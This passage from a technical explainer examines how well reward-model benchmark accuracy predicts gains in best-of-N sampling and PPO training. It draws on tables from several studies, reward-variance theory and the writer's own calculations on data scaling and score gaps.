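|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.052 |
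| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.044 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 0.032 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 0.016 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | |

At 70% accuracy, one more point increases the gain by about 4%. Drawing 32 answers instead of 16 would increase it by 17%. Accuracy in this table is how often the reward model picks the truly better of two random answers from the language model, so the table doesn't apply directly to benchmark scores.

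Real reward models don't always behave this way. Wen and colleagues trained ten of them on data with different shares of flipped labels. They let each one in turn stand in for true quality and treated the other nine as imperfect copies. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the copy delivered:

$$\frac{\text{quality with the copy} - \text{quality at the start}}{\text{quality with the true standard} - \text{quality at the start}}$$

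Accuracy on RewardBench's prompts correlated with this share at 0.75 in best-of-N sampling and 0.64 in reinforcement learning. The experiment used a language model that is now old, but the true standard was known.

It also revealed a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. When a developer selects harder for a high reward, true quality can start to fall while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization. In the simple model, true quality never falls and only rises more slowly than the reward. The results looked like this when one of the ten reward models was the standard, but with another as the standard, quality declined noticeably for nearly all the copies as *N* grew, even though some of them were about as accurate as copies in the first case.

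### Reinforcement learning with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues also used the 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This model, called the policy, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before the training. The table shows its average afterward and the same reward model's best-of-16 result. Rows with the same description mostly differ in learning rate or number of passes.

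| Reward model's base | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B RL | Both mixes | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both mixes | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Both mixes | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix | 59.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
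| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix, flipped labels | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix, flipped labels | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu mix, flipped labels | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both mixes | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both mixes | 71.9 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
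| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu mix | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork mix | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork mix | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

The first nine reward models score between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the nine resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The fourth and seventh reward models have the same listed settings, yet their policies scored 0.8 points apart, so much of that 1.2-point range could be due to chance.

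For each reward model, the team tried several settings and reported the best checkpoint during training, which may hide some differences between the reward models. If a weaker reward model caused over-optimization late in training, the reported score wouldn't show it.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores in the table and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in reinforcement learning. One of them can be compared directly with the models in the fourth and seventh rows because it was trained with the same pairs, learning rate and number of passes. Changing only the base model raised the RewardBench 2 score by 9.9 points and the best-of-16 result by 1.4, but lowered the reinforcement learning result by 3.5 (own calculation).

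The training prompts matter too. PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix, but the last two reward models had not trained on those prompts. The last one had the same base model, learning rate and number of passes as the fourth and seventh. It scored 6.1 points higher on the benchmark, but its results were 1.4 points lower in reinforcement learning and 4.1 points lower in best-of-16 sampling (own calculation).

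Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72 (own calculation). The five mismatched reward models also have the five highest scores on the older RewardBench, so the choice of benchmark doesn't explain the negative correlation.

Nobody seems to have shown why the mismatch hurts performance so much. Tulu 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so the cause must lie in their later training. Best-of-N sampling may be less sensitive because all the answers come from the unchanged language model, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Reducing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't eliminate the gap. These results come from only one policy, so the size of the effect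 may differ with others.

### Weaker links in other experiments

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) checked PPE against human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs and used them to tune a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on answers from the tuned models and three untuned ones.

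The best tuned model had an Arena score of 1216, and the untuned Llama had 1178. Assuming the usual Elo scale, the tuned model would win about 55% of direct comparisons between the two (own calculation). Four of the nine tuned models scored slightly below the untuned one, but the differences were within the margin of error.

PPE's measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. With only nine reward models, the true value could be from about 0.2 to 0.95 (own calculation). The older RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores, but the team had picked reward models that did well on it, so their RewardBench scores covered a narrow range.

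Average accuracy on PPE's correctness part has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores, which falls to 0.33 without the top model, Athene-RM-70B (own calculation from the published figures). Accuracy on a reward model's weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in a reward model during training, so one bad category may do more harm than a good one can offset.

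In a newer experiment, reported in *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs and used each to train the same Llama policy with PPO. Accuracy on the older RewardBench correlated at only 0.34 with how often the resulting policy's answers beat those of the starting policy, while accuracy on RM-Bench correlated at 0.78. But ten reward models are too few to establish that RM-Bench is the better guide. The 95% intervals for these correlations run from about −0.4 to 0.8 for RewardBench and from 0.3 to 0.9 for RM-Bench (own calculation).

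Huo and colleagues got 0.89 with their own benchmark, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect properties such as correctness or verbosity in the reward model's hidden state. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the same ten reward models.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation for part of this. Unlike accuracy, reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the rewards are. If all of a policy's likely answers get nearly the same reward, the algorithm gets little signal for changing their probabilities.

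Suppose a policy gives each of three answers to a prompt with probability 1/3, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model X ranks all three pairs of answers correctly, while reward model Y ranks one pair incorrectly.

| Answer | True quality | Reward from X | Reward from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

In the simplest form of the algorithm, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the policy turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax function. Each score changes in proportion to

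$$\text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

With X, the average reward is 0.50, so the good answer's score rises by 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.007. With Y, the average is 0.40, so the score rises by 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.2. After one full step, the probability of the good answer is 33.6% with X and 40.3% with Y. The average true quality rises from 0.5 to 0.502 with X and to 0.547 with Y, so the gain is about 20 times as large with the less accurate reward model (own calculation).

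Y's mistake does make the bad answer more likely than the middling one, and if the policy couldn't produce the good answer, training with Y would make the policy worse. In best-of-N sampling, X is never worse than Y, because only how the reward model ranks the answers matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

The relevant spread is the variance of the rewards over the policy's own answers to a prompt, called the reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

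Multiplying X's rewards by 25 would solve the problem in the example but not in general, because a reward model can give widely spaced rewards to answers that a policy almost never generates and nearly equal rewards to answers it generates often. Variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another slowly.

The team tested the theory on a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, with another reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for true quality. It put all the reward models on the same scale first. Here are four of the seven it compared:

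| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs of the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on pairs of other models' answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True standard | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True standard, squeezed to reduce variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Models improved significantly more slowly when trained with the squeezed version than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than the true standard. With longer training, gains from the imperfect ones leveled off sooner, and true quality could decline.

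After one pass, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers, which is what benchmarks usually measure. Two of the seven reward models were perfectly accurate by design and also had the lowest variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

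A separate test with public reward models supports using both accuracy and reward variance. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own reward rose the most, but true quality didn't improve correspondingly because the model was inaccurate.

If the Llama-based reward models gave Tulu's answers nearly equal rewards, this low variance might explain part of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. They didn't report the variance.

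### What does doubling the data buy?

Accuracy measures the value of preference data only indirectly. The September 2026 experiment by Aouad and colleagues measured it more directly, using the true reward reached in best-of-N sampling. The gain in true reward followed the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, only slightly better than it followed log *M* (R² of 0.992 versus 0.990 for the smallest reward model).

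Within the tested range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, it hardly matters which curve is right. The last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000, brings 10% of the total rise over that range under the square-root curve and 11% under the plain logarithm. The curves differ much only far outside the data, since going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would add another 85% of that rise under the square-root curve and 111% under the plain logarithm (own calculations).

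Doubling a dataset therefore keeps helping, but each doubling takes twice as many new comparisons as the one before. Under the square-root curve, each comparison added between 600 and 1,200 is worth about 340 times as much as one added between 150,000 and 300,000 (own calculation). A developer with 1,000 comparisons should probably collect more, but one with 300,000 needs a good reason to pay for another 300,000 of the same kind.

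More data also has to go with enough selection. The theory of Aouad and colleagues limits the gain to roughly

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *K* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-N sampling, *K* is about ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.0 for 8,192, the most they tested. With a small *N*, even a perfect reward model has little to choose from. With a large *N* and little data, selection favors the reward model's errors.

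To find the best *N* for each reward model, they needed the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. They also simulated an idealized form of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to sampled answers with higher rewards, and the square-root curve fit about as well (0.991). But they didn't train a policy, so the result could not reflect any slow learning caused by low variance.

### How large does a gap have to be?

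The 14 reward models in the PPO table that were trained without flipped labels form 90 pairs with different RewardBench 2 scores. From these pairs, the table gives a rough estimate of how often the higher-scoring reward model also gives the better result (own calculation).

| Gap on RewardBench 2 | Pairs | Better in best-of-16 | Better after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 33 | 76% | 24% |
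| 5 to 10 points | 30 | 63% | 27% |
| 10 points or more | 27 | 93% | 4% |

For best-of-N sampling, a developer should look for a lead of about 10 points before relying on the average score alone. The percentages are imprecise because the pairs overlap, and the dip in the middle row is probably not a real pattern. More than half of the wrong predictions involve the two reward models trained only on the Skywork mix, whose averages are raised largely by their Focus and Safety scores. A smaller lead in a relevant domain, such as Math for a math application, may be more useful than a larger lead in the average score.

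Among these 14 reward models, no gap in benchmark score was large enough to reliably predict which would give the better policy after PPO. The reward model that scored 72.9 produced a policy 5.7 points worse than the policy from the one that scored 49.8. Among the nine matched reward models, the higher-scoring one gave the better policy in only 13 of 35 pairs. Scores far below 50 were a warning sign, but above that level, whether the reward model matched the policy mattered more than its score.

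There is too little evidence to set a threshold for DPO. The reward model that led PPE's correctness tests by 5 points produced the policy that people liked best, but accuracy poorly predicted how the policies from the other eight ranked.

A paired test on RewardBench 2 can reliably detect a gap of about 3 points or more, but even a statistically real gap can be a poor guide to which reward model is better for either use. Before an expensive training run, developers can sample answers from the policy they plan to train, label a few hundred pairs, and measure the reward model's accuracy on those pairs and its reward variance.
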